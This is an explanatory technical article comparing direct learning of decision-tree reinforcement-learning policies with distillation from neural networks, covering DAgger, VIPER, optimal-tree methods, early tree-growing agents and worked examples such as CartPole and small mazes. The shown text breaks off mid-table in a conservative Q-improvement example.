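# Learning Decision-Tree Policies Directly or Distilling Them from Neural Networks

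## Decision-tree policies and the two ways to obtain them

A decision-tree policy is a rule for acting that tests features of the current situation one after another and takes the action at the leaf it reaches. Such policies are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters what the network will do. A small tree fits on a page, and a person can follow it from the root to a leaf.

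There are two ways to obtain a decision-tree policy. Direct learning searches for a tree by the reward it earns, without copying another policy. Distillation first trains a strong policy (the teacher), usually a neural network, and then fits a tree (the student) to its behaviour. Kohler, Akrour and Preux observe in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (2026) that most researchers have used distillation. Whether it produces smaller, better or more trustworthy trees is a separate question, which takes some technical background to answer.

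### Acting over time

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a distribution of starting states. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. Its return is the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards discounted:

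$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $s_t$ the state at step $t$, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number just below 1 in most work.

A good example is CartPole, a small task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart that runs along a track. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test tasks, gives the rules in its *Cart Pole* documentation. At each step the agent sees four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Every step earns 1 point. The episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. A flawless episode therefore earns 500 points without discounting, or about 99 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

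Two further quantities matter for distillation. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. When the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, both pushes have almost the same Q-value under a good policy, because the next push can undo a bad one. When the pole is close to 12 degrees and falling, the wrong push ends the episode and loses all later reward.

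### A tree for CartPole

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a CartPole tree with four paths from root to leaf and explained each of them. The tree tests which way the pole is turning and which way it leans. On all four paths, it pushes the cart towards the side on which the pole leans, whether the pole is still falling that way or already swinging back. Pushing left when the pole leans left, for example, swings the pole back to the right. The two halves of the tree below the root are almost the same, and the root test affects the policy only through the small difference between them. If the halves were identical, a single test would suffice.

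This tree has depth 2 and size 3, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path and size is the number of tests in the whole tree. A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d - 1$ tests, and a tree with $n$ tests has $n + 1$ leaves. Depth limits how much work it takes to follow one decision, since it bounds the longest path an auditor must trace (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, 2026). The work of checking the whole policy depends on size.

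A deep tree can have few tests. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) obtained a tree of depth 18 with only 99 tests, where a full tree of that depth would have 262,143. Papers also differ in how they count nodes. Many include the leaves, which would make this a tree of 199 nodes.

### Why trees need their own training methods

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the objective would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves them all in the direction of improvement. This calculation isn't useful for a decision tree. Suppose a node tests whether the pole's angle exceeds 0.02 radians, and the angle is 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.021 changes neither the test result nor the action, so the derivative is zero. The action stays the same until the threshold reaches 0.05, then changes abruptly. Choosing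 the feature is harder still, because there is no halfway point between testing the angle and testing the velocity. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes both obstacles and adds that finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in general, and that the number of candidate trees grows exponentially with depth.

CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984, builds a tree from labelled examples without using gradients. It starts with all the examples at the root, tries every feature and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the two groups purest. The usual measure for classification is the Gini impurity, $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of examples with label $c$. It is 0 when all examples have the same label and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. CART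 then splits each group in the same way until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a size limit.

Marton works through the first split on an invented list of 20 Titanic passengers, of whom 7 survived. The impurity at the root is $1 - (7/20)^2 - (13/20)^2 = 0.455$. The best split, at age 18.5, separates 4 younger passengers (3 survivors) from 16 older ones (4 survivors) and lowers the average impurity to 0.375. The same procedure can fit a policy, with states in place of passengers and actions in place of survival.

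CART is greedy, meaning it chooses the best immediate split and never revisits it. Suppose the right action is "left" when two features are both high or both low, and "right" otherwise. If the examples are spread evenly, splitting either feature at its midpoint leaves both groups as mixed as before. CART therefore measures no gain from the split, even though a correct two-level tree would have to start with it. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, cite a 1996 result by Kearns that greedy learners can produce arbitrarily poor trees. Most distillation methods share this weakness because they run CART or a similar algorithm in every round.

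### Distillation step by step

CART needs labelled examples, and a trained teacher can supply any number of them. The simplest procedure is to run the teacher, record each state and the action the teacher takes, and fit a tree to these pairs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) does this with 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes.

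Once the tree chooses the actions, it does not stay in the states that the teacher visited. One mistake can lead it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a student that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the teacher's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps. For 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 250 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if the error rate stayed the same throughout the episode.

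Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). With a tree as the student it runs as follows:

1. Run the teacher, and record the states it visits and its action in each.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Run the tree, and collect the states that it visits.
4. Label those states with the actions the teacher would have taken there, and add them to the record.
5. Fit a new tree to the whole record and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

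The record thus comes to include the states the student actually reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that, for a suitable learner and enough rounds, the student's extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on the collected states and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to this cost. If the teacher could recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the improvement is large. In CartPole, one mistake can forfeit the rest of the episode, so $u$ is of the order of $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

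DAgger also needs a simulator and a teacher it can query during training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, prefer to use only the teacher's recorded data. They object that DAgger adds some states the teacher would never reach, and that these states still affect the tree.

### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how badly this can fail, using a row of states with a prize just off the row near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. A policy that always goes left differs from the teacher only in the state where the teacher turns off the row to collect the prize, yet it earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly as much as the teacher,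 despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

Their algorithm, VIPER, keeps the DAgger loop and gives each state $s$ a weight:

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher. The weight is the difference between what the teacher can expect from this state and what is left after the worst possible action. In CartPole it is close to zero for an upright pole and large for one about to fall. Before each fit, VIPER draws a fresh sample from the record, picking states with probability proportional to their weights, and passes the sample to ordinary CART. Critical states turn up many times in the sample and harmless ones seldom, so a tree with few tests spends them where errors are expensive. Some teachers have no Q-values, only action probabilities; VIPER then uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$.

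VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger in the video game Pong, which Bastani and colleagues reduced to seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. For a perfect score of 21, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (384 of them tests), while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In Bastani and colleagues' version of cart-pole, a tree with a single test was enough for a perfect score.

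The proofs behind VIPER's weighting assume a convex training problem, but fitting a tree is not convex, so VIPER is a heuristic for trees. With two actions, the weight is exactly the return lost by choosing the wrong one. With three or more, it reflects the worst action, even if the tree is only likely to confuse two harmless ones. VIPER also trains the tree to match the teacher, although a small tree might do better with a different plan. The return lost in this way is called the imitation gap.

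### What direct methods need, and what they promise

Direct methods have no teacher, so they need another source of information about the task. The most demanding ones require the full model, with explicit values for every transition probability and reward. One example is OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), which Vos and Verwer introduced in 2023. It gives the model and a limit on tree size to an optimisation solver, which, given enough time, finds a tree and proves that no other tree within the limit has a higher return. VIPER may also find the best tree, but it cannot prove that the tree is optimal.

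Other methods need only simulator access, so they can run the task and observe what happens. Most come without a proof. DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), the 2024 method by Vos and Verwer that produced the CartPole tree above, repeatedly refits a tree in the direction that raises the return, and can get stuck in a local optimum. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), by Topin and colleagues, treats the tree's tests as actions that the agent can take before it acts in the task. Vos and Verwer wrote in 2024 that this approach requires the full model. Kohler and colleagues call that a misunderstanding, and their own experiments train such policies from interaction alone.

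A method that uses a simulator can still prove that a tree is optimal. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this by searching systematically through all small trees and skipping those that could not behave differently from trees already tried. The resulting tree is provably optimal, but only for a task without randomness, for thresholds on a chosen grid, and for a chosen set of starting states. Any claim that a tree is "optimal" depends on conditions like these, so a comparison has to state them.

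The third possible source is logged data, a fixed record of past behaviour that gives the learner no chance to try anything new. The main early example is the tree-based batch method that Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel published in 2005. Bastani and colleagues ran a version with a tree as the policy on cart-pole, and it reached 104.3 points out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. That version could keep collecting episodes, so the result does not show how well a tree can do from a fixed record.

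### A tree that acts and a tree that describes

A directly learned tree is itself the policy. A distilled tree can replace the network, which makes the system inherently interpretable because the readable model chooses the actions. Alternatively, the network can remain the policy, with the tree serving as a post-hoc explanation of it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses extracted trees in this second way, as a means of understanding opaque models. It tests them by asking people questions such as which action a cart-pole tree takes in a given state and whether the tree treats left and right symmetrically.

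The same tree can be good as a replacement for its teacher network and bad as a description of it, or the reverse. The usual measure of a description is fidelity, the share of states in which tree and teacher choose the same action. The power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds matches its teacher's first choice in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three choices in 99.9%. The tree is therefore wrong about the network's chosen action in more than a fifth of test states, but it may lose little performance as a replacement if the teacher's second choice is usually nearly as good as its first. A safety proof for the tree does not guarantee anything about a network that differs from it in even a few states.

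### Size, return and trust

The comparison between the two routes uses three criteria: size and depth, return, and trust. Size and depth are easy to count. Return is easy to measure but hard to compare across tasks, so some studies use normalised return, which gives a random policy a score of 0 and the best unrestricted policy a score of 1. Trust is the least precisely defined criterion. It covers whether people can follow the tree and predict what it will do, whether a program can prove that the tree is safe, and whether the tree itself chooses the actions.

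A tree's size is an imperfect measure of its readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) points out that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its tests use attributes that people understand. The same paper shows that distillation preserves return unevenly, even with a generous size limit of 1,024. The CartPole tree averages 488 against its teacher's 500. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scores 5,023 against its teacher's 8,898. On one version of LunarLander, a landing task, the tree beats its teacher by 233 to 149.

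Return can also hide behavior that matters for trust. A CartPole tree with a fixed push at each leaf cannot hold the pole still the way a network with finely graded forces can, but the score measures only whether the pole stays up, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* also measures how far the pole strays and how often the force changes direction. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree built by Bastani and colleagues scored a perfect 250 in testing, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavers and can miss the ball. After they added one more test at the top of the tree, the program proved that the new tree never loses.

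## Why the best small tree may not resemble the best policy

Suppose a reader will accept a tree of depth at most $D$, and let $\Pi_D$ be the set of all such trees. Distillation searches this set for the tree that disagrees least with a teacher $\pi^*$ on some collection $\mu$ of states. Direct learning searches it for the tree with the greatest return:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi_D} \Pr_{s \sim \mu}\left[\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\right] \qquad \text{against} \qquad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_D} J(\pi)$$

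If some tree in the set copies the teacher exactly, it earns the teacher's return, so for a good teacher the choice of objective hardly matters. Otherwise, every tree disagrees with the teacher in some states, and the tree with the fewest disagreements may not be the one with the highest return.

Let $\pi_D$ be the tree with the greatest return in the set and $\hat\pi$ the tree that distillation finds. The return lost relative to the teacher then has two parts:

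$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D)\right] + \left[J(\pi_D) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

The first bracket is the price of the size limit, which no method can avoid. The second is the imitation gap.

### Trees with no tests at all

A tree of depth 0 takes the same action everywhere, so the two policies that Bastani and colleagues compare on their row of states, "always left" and "always right", are both depth-0 trees. Suppose the row has 19 states and the agent starts in the middle. Near the left end, the teacher turns off the row to collect a prize of 30, and the right end holds a prize of 29.5. Always going left disagrees with the teacher in one of the ten states along its path and earns nothing, while always going right disagrees in nine of ten and earns 29.5. Limiting the tree to depth 0 therefore reduces the reward by only 0.5, but choosing the tree with fewer disagreements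 reduces it by a further 29.5. With a single test, the tree could go left until it reached the turning and then collect the prize of 30.

Counting disagreements is a crude measure, and Bastani and colleagues prove that a better one would close the gap completely. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t V^{\pi^*}(s_t) - Q^{\pi^*}(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right]$$

Each term is the return lost if the tree chooses one action and the teacher then takes over. For "always right", the terms are zero in the first eight states, because the teacher could still turn round and fetch the larger prize. In the ninth state, stepping right commits the agent to the smaller prize and loses 0.5 of return. A tree that minimised this sum would also maximise return.

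CART can't optimize this sum directly because it needs a fixed list of examples, and the states in the sum are those the tree itself visits, which change with every candidate tree. VIPER instead uses states that the teacher and earlier trees visited, and it weights every mistake by how much the worst action in that state would lose. This approximation fails in this example. In every state on the teacher's path, some action ends the episode without a prize (turning off the row in the wrong place, for instance), so all nine states get the same weight of 30. The teacher's action is "left" in eight of them. With a depth limit of 0, VIPER would therefore choose "always left" in every round, just as DAgger would.

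### A slippery maze

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives a less artificial example. A robot starts in the lower left corner of a small maze and has to reach the exit in as few steps as possible. Each move has a 10% chance of taking it into the wrong neighbouring cell, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Storm, a program that computes optimal policies from a full model, finds that the only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average. If each test compares one coordinate with a number, the smallest tree that reproduces this policy has depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 averages 13.3 steps.

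The depth-2 tree keeps the robot away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze in the upper left. Slips still occasionally carry the robot there, and the tree handles those cells badly. In one cell, it steers the robot into a wall until another slip moves it on. This matters little because the tree's own route avoids the area. The size limit adds half a step, about 4%, but the tree has at most three tests, whereas a tree of depth 4 can have up to 15.

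Andriushchenko and colleagues use the maze to separate two problems. The mapping problem is to write a given policy as a tree of depth $D$. The synthesis problem is to find the tree of depth $D$ with the greatest return, whatever policy it represents. In this maze, no tree of depth 2 represents the optimal policy, but there is a depth-2 tree with a good return. Distillation is an approximate form of mapping, because it tolerates some disagreement but still aims at one fixed policy. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not distil a depth-2 tree for comparison, so we can't tell from this example how large the imitation gap is.

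Mapping can also fail when an optimal policy would fit within the size limit. Many tasks have several optimal policies, and a solver returns one regardless of how complicated it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues found optimal policies that fit in trees of depth 2 in cases where the optimal policy from the solver Storm did not fit even in depth 5. A policy also specifies actions in states where the choice makes no difference. When the researchers removed the goal states and the states that the policy never reaches, dtControl, a tool that maps policies to trees, produced trees that were in some cases 5 to 10 times smaller.

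### Four cells and a tie

Kohler and colleagues show the effect of ties in a two-by-two grid. The goal is the lower right cell, where the agent stays once it arrives. Only actions taken there earn a reward, so the agent should arrive as soon as possible. It should go right from the lower left cell and down from the upper right cell. Right and down are equally good from the upper left cell, and all four directions are equally good in the goal.

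This makes eight optimal policies, two of which fit a tree with a single test. One goes right in the left column and down in the right column. The other goes right in the bottom row and down in the top row. Four of the remaining six go up or left in the goal, so they use three different actions and need more than the two leaves of a single-test tree.

Suppose the teacher goes right from the upper left cell and left in the goal. Two candidate trees each disagree with it in one cell:

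| Left column | Right column | Disagrees with the teacher in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | down | the goal | optimal |
| right | left | the upper right cell | an agent in the top row moves back and forth forever |

Counting cells doesn't distinguish the two trees. Counting visits is worse because it favours the tree that gets stuck. A teacher that reaches the goal stays there for the rest of the episode, so the goal accounts for most of the recorded visits.

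Kohler and colleagues trained teachers with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates it after every step. Over 100 runs, the teachers consistently became optimal no matter how the algorithm broke ties between actions, but the tie-breaking method greatly affected the trees. When Q-learning chose the first tied action on its list, it usually produced a teacher that goes left in the goal, and DAgger and VIPER found an optimal tree less often. When it chose at random, VIPER found one almost every time.

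With exact Q-values, all actions in the goal would tie, so VIPER would give the goal a weight of zero and drop it from the sample. One test is then enough for the other three cells. However, Q-learning only estimates the Q-values, and its estimates may well favour the action it has repeated most often.

The grid is weaker evidence against distillation than the maze in one respect. A different optimal teacher would fix the problem in the grid, and choosing at random between tied actions does not lower the return. The maze has only one optimal policy, which a depth-2 tree cannot represent, so breaking ties differently cannot help there.

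### What the DAgger guarantee assumes

The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove for DAgger does not rule out such failures. It limits the return lost to about $uT\epsilon_N$ after enough rounds, where, as before, $T$ is the length of an episode and $u$ is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the teacher then takes over. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in $\Pi$, the set of policies the student can represent, achieves over the states collected in all $N$ rounds. More data brings the student closer to this error but not below it.

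To get from this bound to good performance, Ross and colleagues assume that for any distribution of states, some policy in $\Pi$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$. A tree of unlimited size can meet this assumption with $\epsilon$ close to zero because it can keep splitting until it separates all the states, which a small tree can't do. In the four-cell grid, with a teacher that goes left in the goal, every tree with one test is wrong in at least one cell, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.25 if the four cells are equally common. A wrong step in this grid loses at most two rewards, so over 100 steps with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the bound allows the tree to lose $2 \times 100 \times 0.25 = 50$ rewards, about half of what the agent can earn.

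The bound also compares the student with the teacher, not with the best tree of the same size. A small value of $uT\epsilon_N$ would show that the distilled tree is good, but a large value would not show whether a better small tree exists, which is what matters when the size limit is tight.

Vos and Verwer similarly object that imitation is guaranteed to become optimal in the limit only if the student is as expressive as the teacher. Their example is FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes that end the episode. On a 12-by-12 version, the teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, and VIPER's depth-3 tree uses some of its leaves to copy what the teacher does there. But the tree's own route stays on the left, where it has too few leaves to keep the agent out of the holes.

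*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin et al.) makes the more general claim that distillation produces poorly performing trees when a tree approximates the expert poorly. This is a fair warning about distillation, but it doesn't apply to trees in general. "Always right" approximates its teacher about as badly as a policy can, yet it is the best tree of its size.

### Why finding the best small tree is hard

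Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that solving the synthesis problem directly is NP-hard, even with the full model. They show that a fast method for finding the best tree would also solve a well-known hard problem, exact cover by 3-sets. Given a set of elements and a list of triples, the task is to decide whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. For the elements 1 to 9 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, the answer is yes, because {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contain each element once.

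To turn a puzzle with $n$ elements into an MDP, they build a chain of $n + 3$ states that ends in a goal. Each state has its own action that leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end. In the example, a tree that reaches the goal must take a different action in each of the 12 states, so it needs a separate leaf for each one. The features can only test whether the state belongs to a certain triple or whether it is one particular state. The depth limit is $n/3 + 2$, which is 5 here.

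If the triples contain an exact cover, a tree of depth 5 can separate all the states. It tests for {1,2,3}, then {4,5,6}, then {7,8,9}. After any yes, three states remain, and two more tests separate them. If all three answers are no, states 10, 11 and 12 remain, and two more tests separate those too. If the tree used {3,4,5} in place of {4,5,6}, state 6 would also remain after three no answers. Two levels of tests that each pick out a single state cannot separate four states. A tree of depth 5 therefore exists only if the triples contain an exact cover.

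This proof gives distillation no advantage, because the best policy in the chain is obvious and the only difficulty is fitting it into a shallow tree. Copying a known policy at the smallest possible depth is therefore just as hard as finding the best tree. Distillation is fast because CART chooses splits greedily and doesn't search for the shallowest tree.

The proof also depends on a depth limit that grows with the puzzle. For a fixed depth, the number of trees grows only polynomially with the number of possible tests, so the problem is not NP-hard in the same sense. There can still be far too many trees to try them all. With 100 possible tests, there are $100^7 = 10^{14}$ ways to fill the seven test nodes of a full depth-3 tree, before choosing any actions for the leaves.

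### Mazes with a shallow optimal tree

For one family of tasks, some shallow tree is provably optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider mazes with a single goal, in which every obstacle is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The agent moves one unit at a time along an axis and tries to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. For $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions, they prove that some optimal policy is a tree of depth $O(\log k + 2^d)$. A node in their trees can compare a weighted sum of coordinates with a threshold, whereas the trees in the slippery maze test one coordinate at a time.

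The proof is constructive, and is easiest to follow in two dimensions:

1. Extend the sides of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each of which is either completely free or completely blocked.
2. Within a free rectangle the agent can't hit anything, so many routes across it are equally short. Mansour and colleagues prove that at least one shortest route to the goal goes to a corner of the rectangle, and from there on moves only from corner to corner.
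3. Compute the shortest distance from every corner to the goal. There are only about $k^2$ corners, up to a constant factor, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can do this.
4. Build a tree that finds the agent's rectangle by binary search over the lines, which takes on the order of $\log k$ tests. For each of its four corners, add the distance from the agent to the corner and the distance from the corner to the goal. A few more tests find the smallest total, and the agent heads for that corner.

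The second step depends on choosing between equally good routes. Mansour and colleagues illustrate this with two optimal policies for the same maze that need trees of different depths. Their theorem is therefore about synthesizing a policy. An ordinary route planner might return the more complicated policy, and a tree that copied it faithfully would be deeper than necessary.

A shallow tree can still be large. With 100 obstacles, each direction can have up to 201 lines, and binary search needs only about eight tests per direction. But the lines create around 40,000 rectangles, and the construction gives each free rectangle its own part of the tree. A person could follow a single decision in such a tree but could not check the whole policy. The depth also grows quickly with the number of dimensions, since $2^d$ is already 1,024 for $d = 10$. Mansour and colleagues don't show that their depth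 is the smallest possible.

The theorem also holds when every move fails with the same probability and leaves the agent where it was. Such failures lengthen all routes in the same proportion, so the best route stays the best. The theorem does not cover the slippery maze, because slips into neighbouring cells make some routes riskier than others. Mansour and colleagues leave other kinds of noise as an open problem.

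### How often the gap matters

These examples prove that an imitation gap can exist and that, in the worst case, it can equal almost the entire return. They cannot show how often the gap matters in practice. Bastani and colleagues designed their row of states to make counting disagreements fail, and Kohler and colleagues chose a grid so small that a single tie decides the outcome. Real tasks may have looser size limits, or teachers that a small tree can copy well enough. Kohler and colleagues still recommend imitation as one of two directions for future research, because it works well in practice and because reinforcement learning usually failed to find the one-test tree on the same grid. On the 13 benchmark MDPs that Vos and Verwer tested, the gap ranged from nothing to about two thirds of the normalised return.

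## Early experiments with trees grown during learning

Starting in 1991, before DAgger and VIPER, several researchers built agents that grow a decision tree while they learn. Most of this work aimed to handle large state spaces rather than to make policies readable. Ordinary Q-learning fills in a table covering every state, and just 20 yes/no features give more than a million states, too many for an agent to visit each one often. A tree lets all the states at a leaf share one set of estimates, so the agent can learn from far less experience.

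The methods share a loop:

1. Start with a single leaf that covers every state and holds a Q-value estimate for each action.
2. Follow the tests from the root to a leaf. Usually take the action with the highest estimate there, and sometimes a random one in order to explore.
3. Use the reward and the next state to improve the leaf's estimates.
4. For every test that could split the leaf, keep separate statistics for the states on each side.
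5. If the two sides differ enough, replace the leaf with the test and two new leaves. Return to step 2.

Once learning ends, choosing the best action at each leaf turns the tree into a decision-tree policy. The methods differ mainly in what counts as "enough" in step 5.

### Splitting where returns differ

Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, compared an early method of this kind, the G algorithm, with neural networks. G uses statistical tests to identify which individual features matter. In one task it reliably found the optimal policy, while the networks failed in every run across many different settings. Chapman and Kaelbling also argued that an earlier network had succeeded because its task was linear. The networks of 1991 were tiny by later standards, so these results are no evidence about the teacher networks that distillation uses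 now.

U-Tree, which McCallum (1996) describes in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, added memory. Its tests can use the current observation, an observation from several steps ago, or past actions. The agent stores every experience at the leaf it belongs to. Below each leaf, it keeps a "fringe" of provisional leaves, with one set for each possible test, and sorts the stored experiences into them. It then uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the returns it expects after two groups of these experiences. This statistical test finds the largest difference, over all numbers $x$, between the two groups' shares of returns below $x$. If the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the provisional leaves become real ones.

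The fringe can be more than one level deep, so U-Tree can find pairs of tests that are useful only together, such as those for the "both high or both low" pattern that CART misses. However, a deeper fringe means checking many more candidates.

McCallum tried U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with faster and slower trucks. The agent steers but doesn't control its speed, and it can look at only one lane in one direction at a time. It loses 10 points for scraping past a slower truck and 1 point for each step with a fast truck honking behind it, and it gains 0.1 for every other step. After looking left and then ahead, the agent no longer sees the left lane, so it must remember what was there. Some situations require three steps of memory. With about 2,500 possible observations, a table of all three-step histories would have more than 15 billion entries. The tree that U-Tree learned had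 143 leaves and drove better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

The original U-Tree works only with features that take a limited set of values. Uther and Veloso (1998), in *Tree Based Discretization for Continuous State Space Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to continuous features by borrowing techniques from regression trees, which predict numbers instead of categories. Their Continuous U-Tree divides the state space as it learns instead of using a preset grid. Pyeatt and Howe took a similar approach in 2001, basing splits on Q-values. In a 2003 version by Pyeatt, each leaf keeps a history of the changes to its Q-values and splits when that history seems to come from two different distributions.

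### Value trees and action trees

All these methods split a leaf when doing so improves the prediction of returns, but a distinction can matter for predicting returns without mattering for the choice of action. U-Tree can therefore make distinctions that the policy does not need, although McCallum's conference paper on it, *Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks*, says that it makes only those the task requires.

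*Policy Tree* (Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling, 2015) gives an example in which a tree that represents the policy is smaller than one that represents the values. An agent in a small grid can sense whether there is a wall next to it in each direction. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.5, so a cell is worth 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 or 0.07, depending on its distance from the goal. A tree that represents these values needs at least five leaves, as well as tests on past observations, because some cells look the same. A tree that represents only the actions needs one test, which checks for a wall above the agent. If there is one, the agent goes right. Otherwise, it goes up.

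Merging neighbouring leaves that share an action would shrink a value tree after training. But it would not always produce the smallest action tree, because tests near the root may separate values well and actions badly. The agent would also still need the experience to learn each value separately before the leaves were merged.

The same choice arises when an algorithm divides a continuous state space into cells. *Variable resolution discretization for high-accuracy solutions of optimal control problems* considers rules for choosing which cells to split, some based on properties of the value function and others on properties of the policy.

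### Growing a policy by gradient

Das Gupta and colleagues propose Policy Tree, a policy gradient method that uses no value trees. It estimates the gradient of the return from experience and follows that gradient. The tree's tests give no useful gradient, but the policies at its leaves are smooth. Each leaf scores every action by a weighted sum of all the features and chooses high-scoring actions with higher probability.

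Training alternates between two phases. For 49,000 episodes, the algorithm improves the weights at the leaves and keeps the tests fixed. It then holds the policy fixed for 1,000 episodes while it evaluates every possible split. The two new leaves would start with their parent's weights, so a split changes the gradient without immediately changing the policy. Suppose that a higher score for "left" would raise the return at a rate of 3 in states with a certain feature and lower it at a rate of 3 in the others. In the unsplit leaf, the two effects cancel and the gradient is 0. After the split, each leaf has its own weight, and the gradients are 3 and -3, whose absolute values add up to 6. Policy Tree makes the split with the largest sum of absolute gradients over all the parameters.

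Das Gupta and colleagues tested Policy Tree on four simple arcade-inspired games, with ten runs of 500,000 episodes each. It significantly outperformed a single unsplit policy in all four. Splitting at random brought no improvement, so the gain was not just a result of having more parameters. In one game, the agent can kill monsters only while wearing a power suit, and in 80% of the runs the tree's first test was whether the agent was wearing one.

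Nothing in these experiments kept the tree small. The stopping rule ends growth if the best split has a lower total than the unsplit tree. But dividing a gradient between two leaves can never reduce the sum of absolute values, so with these settings only estimation error could trigger the rule. The leaves are also hard to read, as Vos and Verwer objected in 2023, because each contains a weight for every combination of feature and action.

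### Conservative Q-improvement

In *Conservative Q-Improvement*, Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) explicitly aimed for a small, readable tree, and they note that small size was not a goal in itself for earlier methods. Their algorithm, CQI, keeps Q-values at the leaves but splits a leaf only if the split is likely to improve the policy.

After each step, CQI applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the leaf $L$ that the agent was in:

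$$Q(L,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(L,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(L',a')\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $r$ the reward, $L'$ the leaf of the next state, and $\alpha$ the learning rate. If the old estimate is 10, the bracketed term is 12, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the new estimate is 10.2.

For each feature, CQI tracks a handful of candidate thresholds, with separate Q-values for the two sides. It estimates the gain from a candidate split as

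$$\Delta = V\left[v_1\left(\max_{a'} Q_1(a') - Q(L,a)\right) + v_2\left(\max_{a'} Q_2(a') - Q(L,a)\right)\right]$$

where $V$ is the share of all steps that the agent spends at the leaf, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the shares of those steps on each side of the split, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the Q-values on each side. Because of the factor $V$, a large improvement in a rarely visited leaf may count for less than a small one in a busy leaf.

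Suppose a CartPole agent spends 40% of its steps at a leaf where pushing left has a Q-value of 10 and pushing right a Q-value of 9. It has just pushed left. Two candidate tests each divide the leaf's visits evenly, with these invented Q-values:

| Test | Answer | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the pole lean left? | yes | 14 | 6 |
| | no | 6 | 12 |
| Is the cart left of the centre? | yes | 16 | 15 |
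| | no | 4 | 3 |

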